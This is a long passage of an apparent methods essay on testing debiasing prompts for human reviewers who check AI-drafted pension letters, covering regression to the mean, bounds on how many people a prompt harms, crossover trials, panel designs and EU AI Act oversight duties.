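The provider might prefer to divide reviewers by skill instead of seniority. Suppose it tests everyone on a set of drafts, splits them into weaker and stronger reviewers, gives them all the box, and tests them again. Even if the box did nothing, the weaker reviewers' scores could rise and the stronger reviewers' scores could fall, which would look as if the prompt helped one group and harmed the other.

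The reason is regression to the mean, the same effect that may have made *Bad News* seem to help the most easily fooled players most. Low scorers have usually been unlucky with their drafts, and their luck won't usually be as bad the second time. The size of the effect depends on the test's reliability, meaning the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people:

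expected distance from the average on the second test = reliability × distance on the first

With a reliability of 0.5, people who scored 10 points below average will score about 5 below it next time, a rise of 5 points without any treatment. People who scored 10 above will fall by about 5. The provider would see a 10-point interaction, and testing more reviewers would make it more statistically significant.

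A control group solves the problem. If the provider randomly chooses who gets the box, the scores of weak reviewers without it will also rise by about 5 points. Subtracting that rise from the change among weak reviewers with the box leaves the box's effect. The provider can also use one test to form the groups and a separate one to measure accuracy before the prompt, so that bad luck on the first test doesn't lower the starting score.

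In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The result depended on whether the researchers used the same cases to measure radiologists' unaided error and their gain from the AI. When they did, weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more, and each extra point of unaided error went with an extra gain of 0.31 points, a highly significant result. When they used separate cases, the relationship was no longer significant.

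### Does experience predict who gains?

Yu and colleagues also tested whether experience predicts who gains from AI. According to the review *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians’ Performance*, some earlier studies found that less experienced doctors benefited more, and others found the opposite. In one of these studies, the less experienced doctors didn't improve significantly, and the researchers suggested that the results varied too much for an improvement to show up. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from comparing a significant result with a non-significant one.

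The radiologists seemed to respond differently to the AI. Yu and colleagues measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the true probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, individual radiologists' average errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. The effect of AI on those averages ranged from 1.3 points worse to 1.4 points better. After shrinking these estimated effects to allow for noise, the researchers split the radiologists at the median. The half that gained more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36. Sorting people by their results guarantees a gap, so this gap is best read as the largest that a perfect predictor of who gains more could find.

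The researchers combined years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would gain more from the AI. Those they expected to gain less improved by 0.09 points, and those they expected to gain more improved by 0.07. Each figure had a margin of error of about 0.3, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but these traits clearly weren't a reliable way to choose who should get the AI. The accuracy of the AI's prediction mattered much more.

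The study tested AI advice, not a prompt, so seniority could still matter for the pension provider's box. But although employers can easily select on seniority, it would have been a poor guide in one of the largest studies of its kind.

### When the effects point in opposite directions

An interaction test can't show that a prompt harms anyone, because it can be significant even when both groups gain, say by eight and two points. In 1985, Mitchell Gail and Richard Simon published a test for effects that point in opposite directions, which statisticians call a qualitative interaction. For each group, one divides the effect by its standard error and squares the result. One then adds up the squares separately for the groups that seem to gain and those that seem to lose, and takes the smaller total. With two groups, this total must exceed 2.71 for significance at the 5% level, which means the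 gain and the loss must each be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero.

Suppose the box raises accuracy by 8 points among people who enjoy thinking (standard error 2) and lowers it by 4 points among everyone else (standard error 3). The interaction is 12 points and highly significant (z = 3.3), so the provider knows that the box affects the two groups differently. Dividing each effect by its standard error and squaring the result gives 16 for the gain and 1.8 for the loss. Since 1.8 is below the threshold of 2.71, the provider does not know that the box harms the second group.

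In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the results for the single adviser had opposite signs, with a 7.5-point loss among mainstream judges and a 5-point gain among sceptics. Based on the published rates at which judges changed their answers, and again ignoring repeated sessions, the loss is about 1.8 standard errors from zero and the gain about 1.3. The smaller of the two squared values is about 1.6, so the data don't show that the adviser helped one group and harmed the other. The 12.5-point gap between the changes would be just significant (z about 2.2) if every session came from a different person, but the comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

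### Which subgroup claims deserve belief?

Researchers who test enough traits will probably find one that seems to matter, even if none does. If a prompt affects everyone equally and they test ten unrelated traits at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one significant interaction between the prompt and a trait. Gelman calls interactions an "escape valve" for studies whose main effect doesn't appear. One of his examples is a claim that the effect of women's monthly cycles on their choice of clothes depends on the weather.

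Medical researchers have a checklist for judging such claims, called ICEMAN (Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses). *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics* lists the five core questions in the version for randomised trials: whether the researchers correctly predicted the direction of the difference, whether earlier evidence supported it, whether an interaction test makes chance an unlikely explanation, whether the researchers tested only a few traits or allowed for the number they tested, and whether they avoided arbitrary cut-offs.

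Buçinca and colleagues' claim about need for cognition does well on several of these. They included the questionnaire because earlier work suggested that people who enjoy thinking gain more from demanding interfaces, and they focused on that one trait. But they reported no interaction test and split people at the median. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* also notes that ICEMAN gives credit for not cutting continuous traits into categories. A median split treats someone just above the middle the same as the person who enjoys thinking most. If the trait follows a bell curve and its effect is linear, the split loses about as much information as discarding a third of the participants.

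A low credibility rating for a difference between two groups doesn't prove that they respond alike. The review *Effectiveness of dual active ingredient insecticide-treated nets in preventing malaria* rated a difference between rural and mixed areas as having "very low credibility" but added that the rating tool isn't meant to rule out a true difference.

Preregistration makes the first question easy to answer. Before the trial, the provider would write down which trait it expects to matter, how it will measure that trait, which group should gain more and on what scale. It can still explore other traits afterwards, but should treat any findings as ideas for the next trial.

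### Averaging predicted effects

Researchers can train a machine-learning model on data from a randomised experiment to predict a prompt's effect on each person from dozens of characteristics, instead of choosing a trait in advance. They can then average the predictions separately for seniors and juniors. This seems safe because the experiment was randomised and averaging should remove errors in individual predictions.

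Persson, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Group Bias in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, show that models that predict a treatment's effect on each person can give biased averages for groups. These models are fitted for accuracy over the whole sample, and they shrink differences between people to avoid fitting noise. Their errors may cancel out across the whole sample but not within a particular group. If seniors are few and respond unusually, the model may pull their predicted effect towards everyone else's. In a simulation with groups of 150 and 100 people, several standard methods gave biased group averages even though the researchers had included group membership as an input.

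Averaging individual ratios can also give the wrong answer for a group, even if each person's ratio is predicted perfectly. Suppose a prompt cuts one reviewer's rate of missed errors from 40% to 20% and leaves another's at 4%. The ratios of their new rates to their old ones average 0.75, which suggests a cut of a quarter. But if both check the same number of wrong drafts, their combined rate falls from 22% to 12%, a cut of almost half.

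For each group, Persson and colleagues propose subtracting the effect measured directly in the experiment from the model's average prediction, then testing whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. They recommend correcting the predictions by only part of this difference, because a full correction can make them less accurate in small groups, where the direct measurement is noisy. If the true bias is *b* and its estimate has a standard error of *σ*, correcting by a fraction *b*²/(*b*² + *σ*²) of the estimated bias minimizes the average squared error. This fraction is 80% when the true bias is twice the standard error and 20% when it is half. In practice, researchers have to estimate *b* as well.

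A provider that only wants to compare seniors with juniors can measure the prompt's effect in each group and test whether the effects differ, without such a model. The model is useful when there are many traits and no obvious groups, but it still needs a large sample. If one planned comparison can require 3,000 people, a few hundred reviewers won't be enough to learn how dozens of traits change a prompt's effect.

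## How many individuals does a prompt harm?

A prompt that helps senior reviewers on average can still harm some of them, and an ordinary randomised trial can't show how many. Each reviewer in the trial judges a draft either with the prompt or without it. If she gets the draft wrong with the prompt, nobody knows whether she would have got it right without it. Asking her to judge the same draft twice doesn't settle this, because her first answer influences her second.

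### Bounds from a single judgement

A trial can still set limits, called bounds, on the share of people harmed. Suppose the pension provider gives all its reviewers the same wrong draft and randomly chooses half of them to get the box. Of those without the box, 60% catch the mistake, compared with 65% of those with it. Every reviewer is one of four types: right either way, wrong either way, right only with the box (helped), or right only without it (harmed). Very different mixtures of these types could produce these results.

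| Type of reviewer | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Right either way | 60% | 25% |
| Helped | 5% | 40% |
| Harmed | 0% | 35% |
| Wrong either way | 35% | 0% |

The share harmed can't exceed 35%, because only 35% of reviewers get the draft wrong with the box, and everyone it harms is among them. The share helped is five points larger than the share harmed, so it lies between 5% and 40%. Testing more reviewers would make the 60% and 65% estimates more precise, but it wouldn't narrow these ranges.

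In general, if *p*<sub>0</sub> is the share of people who are right without the prompt and *p*<sub>1</sub> the share who are right with it, then

max(0, *p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*<sub>0</sub>, 1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)

and the share helped is the share harmed plus *p*<sub>1</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>.

Covariates (characteristics recorded before the trial) can narrow the range. Suppose half of the reviewers are pensions specialists, who catch the mistake 90% of the time without the box and 80% with it. The other half are new recruits, whose rate rises from 30% without the box to 50% with it. The overall rates are still 60% and 65%, but the formula now gives a range of 10% to 20% for the share of specialists harmed and 0% to 30% for recruits, or 5% to 25% of all reviewers. The lower limit is above zero because the box must have harmed some people in any group whose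 success rate it lowers.

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the narrowest range for the share of people harmed that a trial and its covariates allow, and applies the method to a French experiment on help for unemployed people. Moving people from privately run to publicly run job counselling would slightly raise the average chance of finding work within six months. The results without covariates were consistent with no harm to anyone, but adding covariates raised the lower limit above zero, even after allowing for sampling error. Some people who would have found work with private counselling must therefore have stayed unemployed with public counselling, though the method can't identify them.

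Liang and Wu (2025) prove in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* that splitting people into finer groups never widens the true range. But the range estimated from real data tends to be too narrow, because in a small group the prompt will often seem to lower accuracy by chance, and the formula counts that as proof of harm.

To get a single figure instead of a range, researchers have to make assumptions that the trial can't test. For instance, if being right with the box were independent of being right without it, the box would have harmed 0.60 × 0.35, or 21%, of reviewers in the first example. It is more believable that reviewers who would be right without the box are also more likely to be right with it, in which case the box harmed at most 21%.

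### Many judgements from each person

These bounds describe one judgement, which depends on luck as well as skill. An employer usually wants to know whether the box lowers a reviewer's accuracy over many drafts. That is easier to measure, because the same reviewer can judge some drafts with the box and others without it.

Counting the reviewers who scored lower with the box than without it can greatly exaggerate the harm, because scores also vary by chance. Suppose each reviewer judges 40 drafts in each condition and is right about 70% of the time. The difference between her two scores has a standard error of √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 10 percentage points. Even if the box helps every reviewer by 5 points, about 31% of them will seem to do worse with it, counting half of the ties. To reduce that share to 5%, the provider would need each reviewer to judge about 450 drafts per condition.

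*Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?* (Rouder and Haaf, 2021) describes the same problem in the Stroop task, where people name the colour of a printed word and are slower if the word names a different colour. With 100 trials per condition, one person's effect has a standard error of about 28 milliseconds, while the average effect is only about 50 milliseconds. In one dataset, nine people seemed to be faster when the word and colour clashed, but once Rouder and Haaf allowed for noise, it seemed likely that nobody was truly faster in that condition.

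They separated noise from real differences with a multilevel model, which estimates everyone's effect together. For right and wrong judgements, the model can take this form:

log-odds of being right = *a* + *u*<sub>i</sub> + *v*<sub>j</sub> + (*b* + *s*<sub>i</sub> + *t*<sub>j</sub>) × prompt

Here *i* stands for the person and *j* for the item, and "prompt" is 1 with the prompt and 0 without it. Skilled people have a higher *u*<sub>i</sub> and easy items a higher *v*<sub>j</sub>. The prompt's average effect is *b*, and *s*<sub>i</sub> is how far its effect on one person departs from that average. Similarly, *t*<sub>j</sub> is how far its effect on one item departs from the average, since a prompt may help on some drafts and harm on others. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* uses a model with the same structure for reaction times.

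The model estimates how much *s*<sub>i</sub> varies between people, which gives the share harmed. Suppose the average effect is 0.3 log-odds, the standard deviation between people is 0.4, and the effects follow a bell curve. Zero is then 0.75 standard deviations below the average, so about 23% of people have a negative effect. Most of them lose little, since among people who are right 70% of the time without the prompt, only about 9% would lose five percentage points or more.

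A bell curve always extends below zero, so assuming one implies that the prompt harms somebody. But the average and standard deviation could be the same with nobody worse off, if most people gained slightly and a few gained a lot. Rouder and Haaf therefore also fit a model in which nobody's effect can be negative, and compare how well the two models predict the data.

*The truth revisited* (Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, 2020) used this comparison on a task closer to an overseer's, judging whether statements are true. People usually find a statement more believable if they have seen it before. In five of eight data sets, with 1,105 people in all, the researchers found strong evidence that repetition made some people *less* inclined to believe a statement, and they estimated the share at around 20% in each of the five. But when they required odds of at least three to one to classify an individual,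 they could identify only 1.28% of participants as having this reversed effect, and they could not classify 29%.

An employer could easily be in the same position, knowing that a prompt harms some reviewers but not which ones. Suppose effects vary as in the 23% example, and a reviewer scored 15 points lower with the box over 40 drafts in each condition. The average gain is about 6 points, and only about 40% of the variation in observed differences is real, so the best estimate for this reviewer is a loss of about 2 points. There is roughly a one-in-three chance that the box helps her.

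Rouder and Haaf suggest about 100 trials per condition as a rule of thumb for measuring individual effects. Schubert, Hagemann and Göttmann (2021), in *Do Individual Effects Reflect Quantitative or Qualitative Differences in Cognition?*, recommend simulating the planned experiment instead of relying on any general rule.

### A crossover test

Experience didn't predict which radiologists gained from AI advice, so Yu and colleagues suggest measuring each radiologist's response directly, on cases like those in their normal work. The pension provider could measure each reviewer's response to the box with a crossover trial, in which every reviewer works both with and without the box.

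The provider prepares two sets of drafts, matched for topic, difficulty and number of errors. It then randomly assigns reviewers to four groups, which differ in the set they review first and in whether the box appears with the first set or the second.

| Group | First block | Second block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Set A, no box | Set B, box |
| 2 | Set B, no box | Set A, box |
| 3 | Set A, box | Set B, no box |
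| 4 | Set B, box | Set A, no box |

Every draft now appears with the box for some reviewers and without it for others, so an easier set of drafts can't be mistaken for a helpful prompt. In simulations by He and Lee (2022), in *Generalized linear mixed-effects models for studies using different sets of stimuli*, each condition had its own items instead, and the analysis averaged each person's answers and ignored differences between items. With 25 participants, this produced a false positive 11% to 21% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

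Next, the provider plants errors in some of the drafts, so it knows which ones are wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a test in which software inserts errors after the AI has written its draft, because the AI refused to state falsehoods when told to. The test copies common mistakes in machine-written summaries, such as leaving out something relevant or adding a claim the source doesn't support. It also includes surprising but true statements, so people can't score well by objecting to everything odd.

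The planted errors in the two sets should be equally hard to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had changed some of the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the two-point changes and 55% of the four-point changes. They also often disagreed with a planted error without revising their own rating, so the provider should score both the doubts reviewers express and what they finally do with a draft.

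The provider then calculates each reviewer's sensitivity and criterion, with and without the box. If *H* is the share of wrong drafts she flags, *F* is the share of correct drafts she flags, and *z* converts a share into its position on a standard bell curve, then

sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

criterion = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

This version of the criterion is measured from the midpoint between the curves for right and wrong outputs, so it equals the earlier model's threshold minus half the sensitivity. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings, which gives a sensitivity of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. The criterion is positive, so they leaned towards accepting the AI's work.

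A reviewer who catches every error would have infinite sensitivity by this formula. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of drafts she flagged and 1 to the total, so 10 out of 10 becomes 10.5 out of 11.

Both figures are noisy for one person. Suppose a block contains 10 wrong drafts and 30 correct ones, and a reviewer flags half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the correct ones. Her sensitivity is about 1.3, but the change in her sensitivity between blocks has a standard error of about 0.7. A multilevel model also helps with this, since it can estimate every reviewer's sensitivity and criterion together.

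Finally, the provider repeats the exercise some weeks later with new drafts. According to *Response heterogeneity*, researchers need to give each person each treatment more than once to show that individuals respond differently, but such trials are rare because they are long and expensive. If the reviewers whom the box seemed to harm the first time do no worse than the others the second time, the provider has no reason to treat them differently.

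However, the provider shouldn't expect the two sessions to agree closely. If 40% of the variation in observed differences is real, the differences from the two sessions will correlate at only about 0.4, even if every reviewer's true effect stays the same.

### Carry-over

A crossover trial works best when people return to how they were before once the treatment stops. That can happen with a drug, which eventually leaves the body, but a reviewer can't forget being told to consider the opposite. *Designing a stepped wedge trial* gives the same reason for usually avoiding crossovers in trials of staff training, since nobody can "untrain" the staff.

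Suppose the box adds 6 points to everyone's accuracy, and half of that gain remains after the box disappears. Reviewers who get the box second will show a gain of 6 points, but those who get it first will show only 3. The average of 4.5 is too low, and an analyst who ignored the order would also think that the box helps some people more than others. Lasting harm is even easier to miss. If a reviewer gets the box first, becomes needlessly suspicious because of it and stays that way, she will do badly in both blocks and seem unaffected.

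One remedy is to leave a gap between the blocks and discard the first few judgements after the change. *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials* points out that discarding early results relies on an untestable assumption about how long the carry-over lasts. This remedy may work for a habit that fades, but not for something the reviewer has learned permanently. Keeping the two conditions in separate blocks also helps, because people are especially likely to carry a strategy from one to the other when they alternate at random (*Can Adults Accurately Judge Child Weight Status?*).

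The provider can also compare reviewers on their first block alone. Nobody has changed conditions yet, so carry-over can't affect this estimate of the average effect. If the estimate is much larger than the one from the second block, carry-over is a likely reason.

In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with how people's behaviour changes with continued use. They propose trials in which some people always get the advice, some never do, and the rest start or stop getting it at different times. Comparing reviewers who have just lost the box with those who never had it would measure carry-over directly. Comparing those who have always had it with those who have just received it would show whether its effect grows or fades with use.

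This design needs a lot of people to estimate the average effect more accurately than randomising each decision does. In one set of simulations, it needed more than about 175 people when past exposure mattered a lot, and more than about 3,700 when it mattered little. It also compares different people, so it can't show what the box does to any one reviewer.

A simpler option is to have everyone start without the box and then give it to a randomly chosen half. The first scores then contain no carry-over, and the half who continue without the box show how much scores change anyway. If the box affects people differently, score changes should vary more among those who get it. For example, if the changes have a standard deviation of 13 points with the box and 10 without it, the box's effects have a standard deviation of √(13² − 10²), or about 8 points. This assumes that the box's effect on a reviewer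 is unrelated to how her score would have changed without it.

If the average gain is 6 points and reviewers' gains follow a bell curve, the box would harm a little under a quarter of them. The provider would need about 230 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting the extra variation, and even then it wouldn't know which reviewers the box harms.

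## How should an oversight protocol use prompts that do not suit everyone?

An employer that can't tell which reviewers a prompt harms still has to decide whether to use it. It can show the prompt to everyone, to no one, only to the reviewers it expects to benefit, or only for certain cases.

### Four policies

Suppose half the staff resemble the deferential overseer in the signal detection example and half the suspicious one, and the AI is wrong a quarter of the time. As before, the prompt makes the deferential half more accurate and the suspicious half less accurate. For the policy based on cases, suppose software flags 60% of the wrong outputs and 20% of the right ones, and the prompt appears only on flagged outputs. In the last column, a missed error counts as ten times as bad as a false alarm.

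| Policy | Accuracy | Expected loss per output |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 80.4% | 1.62 |
| Prompt for everyone | 78.3% | 1.12 |
| Prompt for deferential staff only, sorted perfectly | 82.0% | 1.35 |
| Prompt for everyone, on flagged outputs only | 82.3% | 1.29 |

Perfect sorting gains less than two points over no prompt, and imperfect sorting can easily lose them. Each suspicious person who gets the prompt by mistake loses 7.4 points, while each deferential person who rightly gets it gains only 3.4. If the employer sorts a share *q* of each type correctly, targeting beats no prompt when

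3.4*q* > 7.4(1 − *q*)

which means that *q* has to be more than about 69%. Sorting by coin toss would give 79.4%, a point worse than leaving everyone alone.

A questionnaire would struggle to sort 69% of people correctly. If its scores and people's thresholds both followed bell curves, and the employer split the staff at the median score, scores and thresholds would have to correlate at about 0.56 to reach that figure. In Peters and Scharlau's experiment, people's trust in the AI correlated at about 0.38 with how much they gained from its correct advice. A questionnaire that predicted thresholds equally well would sort about 62% of people correctly.

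Choosing which cases get the prompt does slightly better here than perfectly choosing which people get it, even though the software is worse than either overseer at telling right outputs from wrong ones. Half of the flagged outputs are wrong, and at that error rate a lower threshold helps both kinds of overseer. On average, the prompt helps on any set of cases where the AI is wrong more than about 31% of the time. But the calculation assumes that reviewers check unflagged drafts as carefully as before. If the pension reviewer assumes that a draft without a box is fine, she may miss more of the 40% of wrong drafts that the software didn't flag.

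The choice depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm. If a missed error is more than 2.25 times as bad, even the suspicious overseers do less damage with the prompt, so everyone should get it. If it is less than 0.4 times as bad, nobody should. Sorting people is worth considering only between those two figures, so an employer should roughly estimate how bad each kind of mistake is before it buys a questionnaire.

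This holds only when the prompt changes people's thresholds. If it makes someone catch fewer errors *and* raise more false alarms, as asking for a second look can when the person lacks the relevant knowledge, it is harmful however missed errors are weighed against false alarms.

### Changing the prompt

An employer may do better to change the prompt than to choose who gets it. One option is to have overseers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used this approach at least part of the time. Without that first answer, nobody can tell whether a person who agrees with the AI was persuaded by it or already thought the same.

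To answer first, the pension reviewer would have to look up the customer's pension age before opening the draft. This would be a real check, but it would repeat much of the work the AI was meant to save. Doing it on one draft in twenty would take less time and still show how she responds when she and the AI disagree.

I would ask for no more than two reasons. The evidence that long lists backfire is weak, but the limit has no downside. I would also change the box to ask for the strongest reason on each side and accept "none found" as an answer, because reviewers who can only answer with faults may invent them.

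Replacing a general warning with a specific check is the better-supported change. A reviewer who is asked "Which year of birth does this draft assume, and which rule gives the age?" knows where to look. The Brazilian residents who had practised on the relevant diseases resisted a misleading case better, and the question about the AI's assumptions reduced overreliance more than the "what if" question did. But specific checks cover only the mistakes someone thought of. Medical students with an incomplete checklist became more confident without becoming more accurate, so the pension provider would need to update its questions as new kinds of error turn up.

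Individual feedback can correct both too much and too little reliance on the AI, which a general warning about overreliance can't. The feedback has to report wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately. Suppose the AI is right on 90 of 100 drafts and a reviewer approves 90. Her rate of agreement with the AI is 90% whether she approved every correct draft and no wrong one, or all ten wrong drafts and only 80 of the correct ones.

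If a reviewer records her own answer first, the provider can also use two measures described in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Relative AI reliance is how often she switched to the AI's answer when she was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often she kept her own answer when she was initially right and the AI was wrong. If she does well on one and badly on the other, she knows which habit to change.

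The evidence for feedback is encouraging but mixed. Feedback improved discrimination in two of three experiments on news headlines, and in the income-prediction task it reduced underreliance but not overreliance. Individual reviewers' results are also noisy. If a reviewer accepts 30% of wrong drafts and the provider plants 20 such drafts a month, her measured monthly acceptance rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a manager shouldn't praise or scold her for a change from 30% to 40%.

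### Support that adapts to the user

In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues used software to choose what help people got with each decision. Participants picked the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person, such as an inactive cook who wanted to lose weight and become more flexible. The software could offer no help, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, or a recommendation with an explanation only if the participant asked for it.

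The researchers first gave 142 people different kinds of help. They then used reinforcement learning to work out from the recorded results which kind of help worked best in which situation. The software used the person's need for cognition, knowledge of the task and record so far, as well as the topic and whether the AI was right.

In two further experiments, with 316 and 964 participants, people were more accurate when their help was chosen to maximise accuracy than when they always received a recommendation and explanation. This was true of people both high and low in need for cognition. In the larger experiment, the low group reached 77% accuracy, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

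This apparent success for personalised support relied on information no employer has, because the researchers told the software when the AI was wrong. The software gained accuracy mostly by making wrong advice less likely to reach people. A real system would have to estimate when the AI is wrong, for example by using the flag in the policy comparison.

Need for cognition made no significant difference to which help was best for accuracy (p = .10). It did matter when the aim was to teach people the task, but the learning benefit for people low in need for cognition in the first experiment didn't recur in the second. Everyone got the version designed for their own group, so we can't tell from the experiments whether the other group's version would have been worse. None of the four kinds of help was a debiasing prompt, but the results support adapting help to the case more than to the person's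 personality.

One reason not to make help optional is that it would probably reach mostly reviewers who already like to think things through. When advice was available on request, people low in need for cognition opened it 21% of the time, compared with 52% for people high in it.

### Different prompts within a panel

When several people judge the same output, an employer can give the prompt to only some of them and combine everyone's verdicts. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists more diverse teams as a common debiasing measure, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* lists second opinions among the interventions that improved reliance. Neither claim is about mixing prompts, but the signal detection model predicts the effect of doing so.

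Suppose three suspicious overseers judge each output independently and the majority decides.

| Members with the prompt | Wrong outputs caught | Right outputs flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.8% | 2.6% | 88.5% |
| One | 73.3% | 5.7% | 89.0% |
| Two | 84.0% | 11.4% | 87.5% |
| Three | 91.1% | 18.4% | 83.9% |

Most of the improvement comes from having three verdicts, since one such overseer without a prompt is right 82.2% of the time. But the prompt that lowers a lone suspicious overseer's accuracy by more than seven points does not lower the panel's accuracy if only one of the three gets it, and the panel catches many more errors.

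The figures depend on reviewers making independent errors, but real reviewers share blind spots. If none of them knows that the pension age changed, three votes are no better than one. In the extreme case where all three see exactly the same evidence, the majority verdict is always that of the member with the middle threshold. Prompting one member then changes nothing, while prompting two lowers accuracy to 74.8%. Prompting one member in three is therefore fairly safe when nobody knows who is suspicious. Panel members should also judge separately before they talk, and preferably before they see the AI's answer, because seeing it seemed to make the freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study more alike.

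Three reviewers cost three times as much as one, which is hard to justify for routine pension drafts. But AI developers who already collect several ratings of each answer could mix prompts at almost no extra cost.

### Is it fair to sort staff by personality?

A questionnaire about need for cognition in effect measures how much someone likes to think, so staff would reasonably worry about who sees their answers. Buçinca and colleagues warn that using traits to personalise support could lead to unfair treatment or discrimination at work, and argue that only the people using a system should decide which traits it may track. De Jong asks who should decide which professionals get reflective support: the system, the organisation or the professionals themselves.

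Once staff learn that saying they enjoy hard problems exempts them from the box, many will also say so when it isn't true. Sorting people by how they handle planted errors is harder to game and measures something closer to the job. Letting people choose for themselves is a problem too, because they often prefer the designs with which they catch the fewest errors.

Software that sorts reviewers may also bring legal duties. *Recital 57* of the EU's AI Act says that AI systems used to allocate tasks according to workers' behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor or evaluate workers, should count as high-risk because they can affect careers and livelihoods. Sending one reviewer only the easy drafts would count as allocating tasks, but showing a box to only some reviewers may not. Some systems in the Act's high-risk categories can claim an exemption, but a system that profiles people can't,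 according to *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

An employer could avoid much of this by giving everyone the same prompt on the same flagged cases. If it does sort people, it should at least not use the results to decide pay or promotion.

### Filling in the box without thinking

A prompt that works in a pilot may stop working once reviewers have seen it many times. De Jong's argument that reviewers may habituate is plausible, but it rests on an analogy with repeated warnings, which people learn to dismiss, rather than on measurements. He also worries that professionals may come to reflect only when a system asks them to. He adds that workplaces with productivity targets leave little time for reflection, and that a rival product without the delay a prompt causes will look more attractive.

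Checking whether reviewers write enough would be a poor defence against rote answers, because a reviewer can paste in the same paragraph each time or have a chatbot write it. Showing the prompt rarely should help, which is another reason to use it only on flagged cases. The best test is whether, after six months, a reviewer still catches more planted errors with the prompt than without it.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

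In the AI Act, a "provider" is the company that supplies an AI system and a "deployer" is the organisation that uses it, so the pension provider would be a deployer. Article 14 requires suppliers of high-risk systems to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but only where appropriate and proportionate. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, this is the only psychological bias named in the Act. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that duty doesn't explicitly mention automation bias.

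This division is awkward because many causes of automation bias, such as workload and time pressure, are under the deployer's control. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that suppliers will treat the duty as a requirement to post a notice. They argue that the Act requires effective oversight, so someone should have to check whether the notice works.

They also point out that the duty may push suppliers towards making overseers too suspicious. A supplier who encourages needless rejections visibly complies with the duty, while the extra mistakes fall on the deployer and may also harm the people whose cases are wrongly overruled. Accepting this would mean lowering the threshold for rejection among staff who are already suspicious, though one can defend it as tolerating human error to keep machines from taking over decisions.

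Making reviewers aware of the risk probably won't achieve much by itself. The caution at the start of Peters and Scharlau's experiment barely moved people's thresholds, and the Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's weaknesses rejected more correct answers without clearly accepting fewer wrong ones. A reviewer who knows that people tend to trust machines still doesn't know whether she does, by how much, or whether the draft she is reviewing is wrong.

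Courts will find the duty hard to enforce because one bad decision rarely shows that the overseer was biased. She might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could look for signs such as approvals made too fast for any real check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also says that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with such requirements. Planted errors would give better evidence than a signed statement that staff have read a notice.

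For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Under the signal detection model, two suspicious overseers who judge independently, either of whom can block an output, catch 82% of errors and flag 18% of correct outputs. With the prompt, one such overseer catches almost as many errors but flags 27% of correct outputs. A second person is expensive but adds evidence, which a warning doesn't.

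None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because the technical standards were late. Those standards could specify what awareness requires in practice. Systems on the market before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The same amendment softened a separate duty, so employers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it.

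The delay leaves time to test prompts before anyone writes them into a standard.

### A rollout plan

The pension provider should start with a pilot that uses planted errors and a crossover design. Before the pilot, it should write down how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more error. If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false alarm, it should accept up to ten.

That number also provides a stopping rule. The provider should stop using the box if it catches no additional errors, or if, at the error rate of ordinary work, it causes more than ten extra false alarms for each additional error caught. The error rate can change the decision. The reviewer who caught 13 more of 50 wrong drafts and rejected 9 more of 50 correct ones had fewer than one extra false alarm per additional error caught. But if only 5% of ordinary drafts are wrong, the same behaviour over 1,000 drafts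 means 13 more errors caught and 171 more false alarms, or about 13 false alarms per error, so the provider should stop.

Checking the results repeatedly increases the risk of stopping because of bad luck. Suppose the box had no effect and the provider tested for a difference at the 5% level on five evenly spaced occasions. There would be about a 14% chance of at least one significant result, and in about half of those cases the box would appear harmful. A 7% chance of dropping a harmless prompt seems acceptable to me, since the provider can test it again.

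The provider should be slower to exempt individual reviewers. It should exempt a reviewer only if she does worse with the box in two separate sessions, because one bad session is usually noise.

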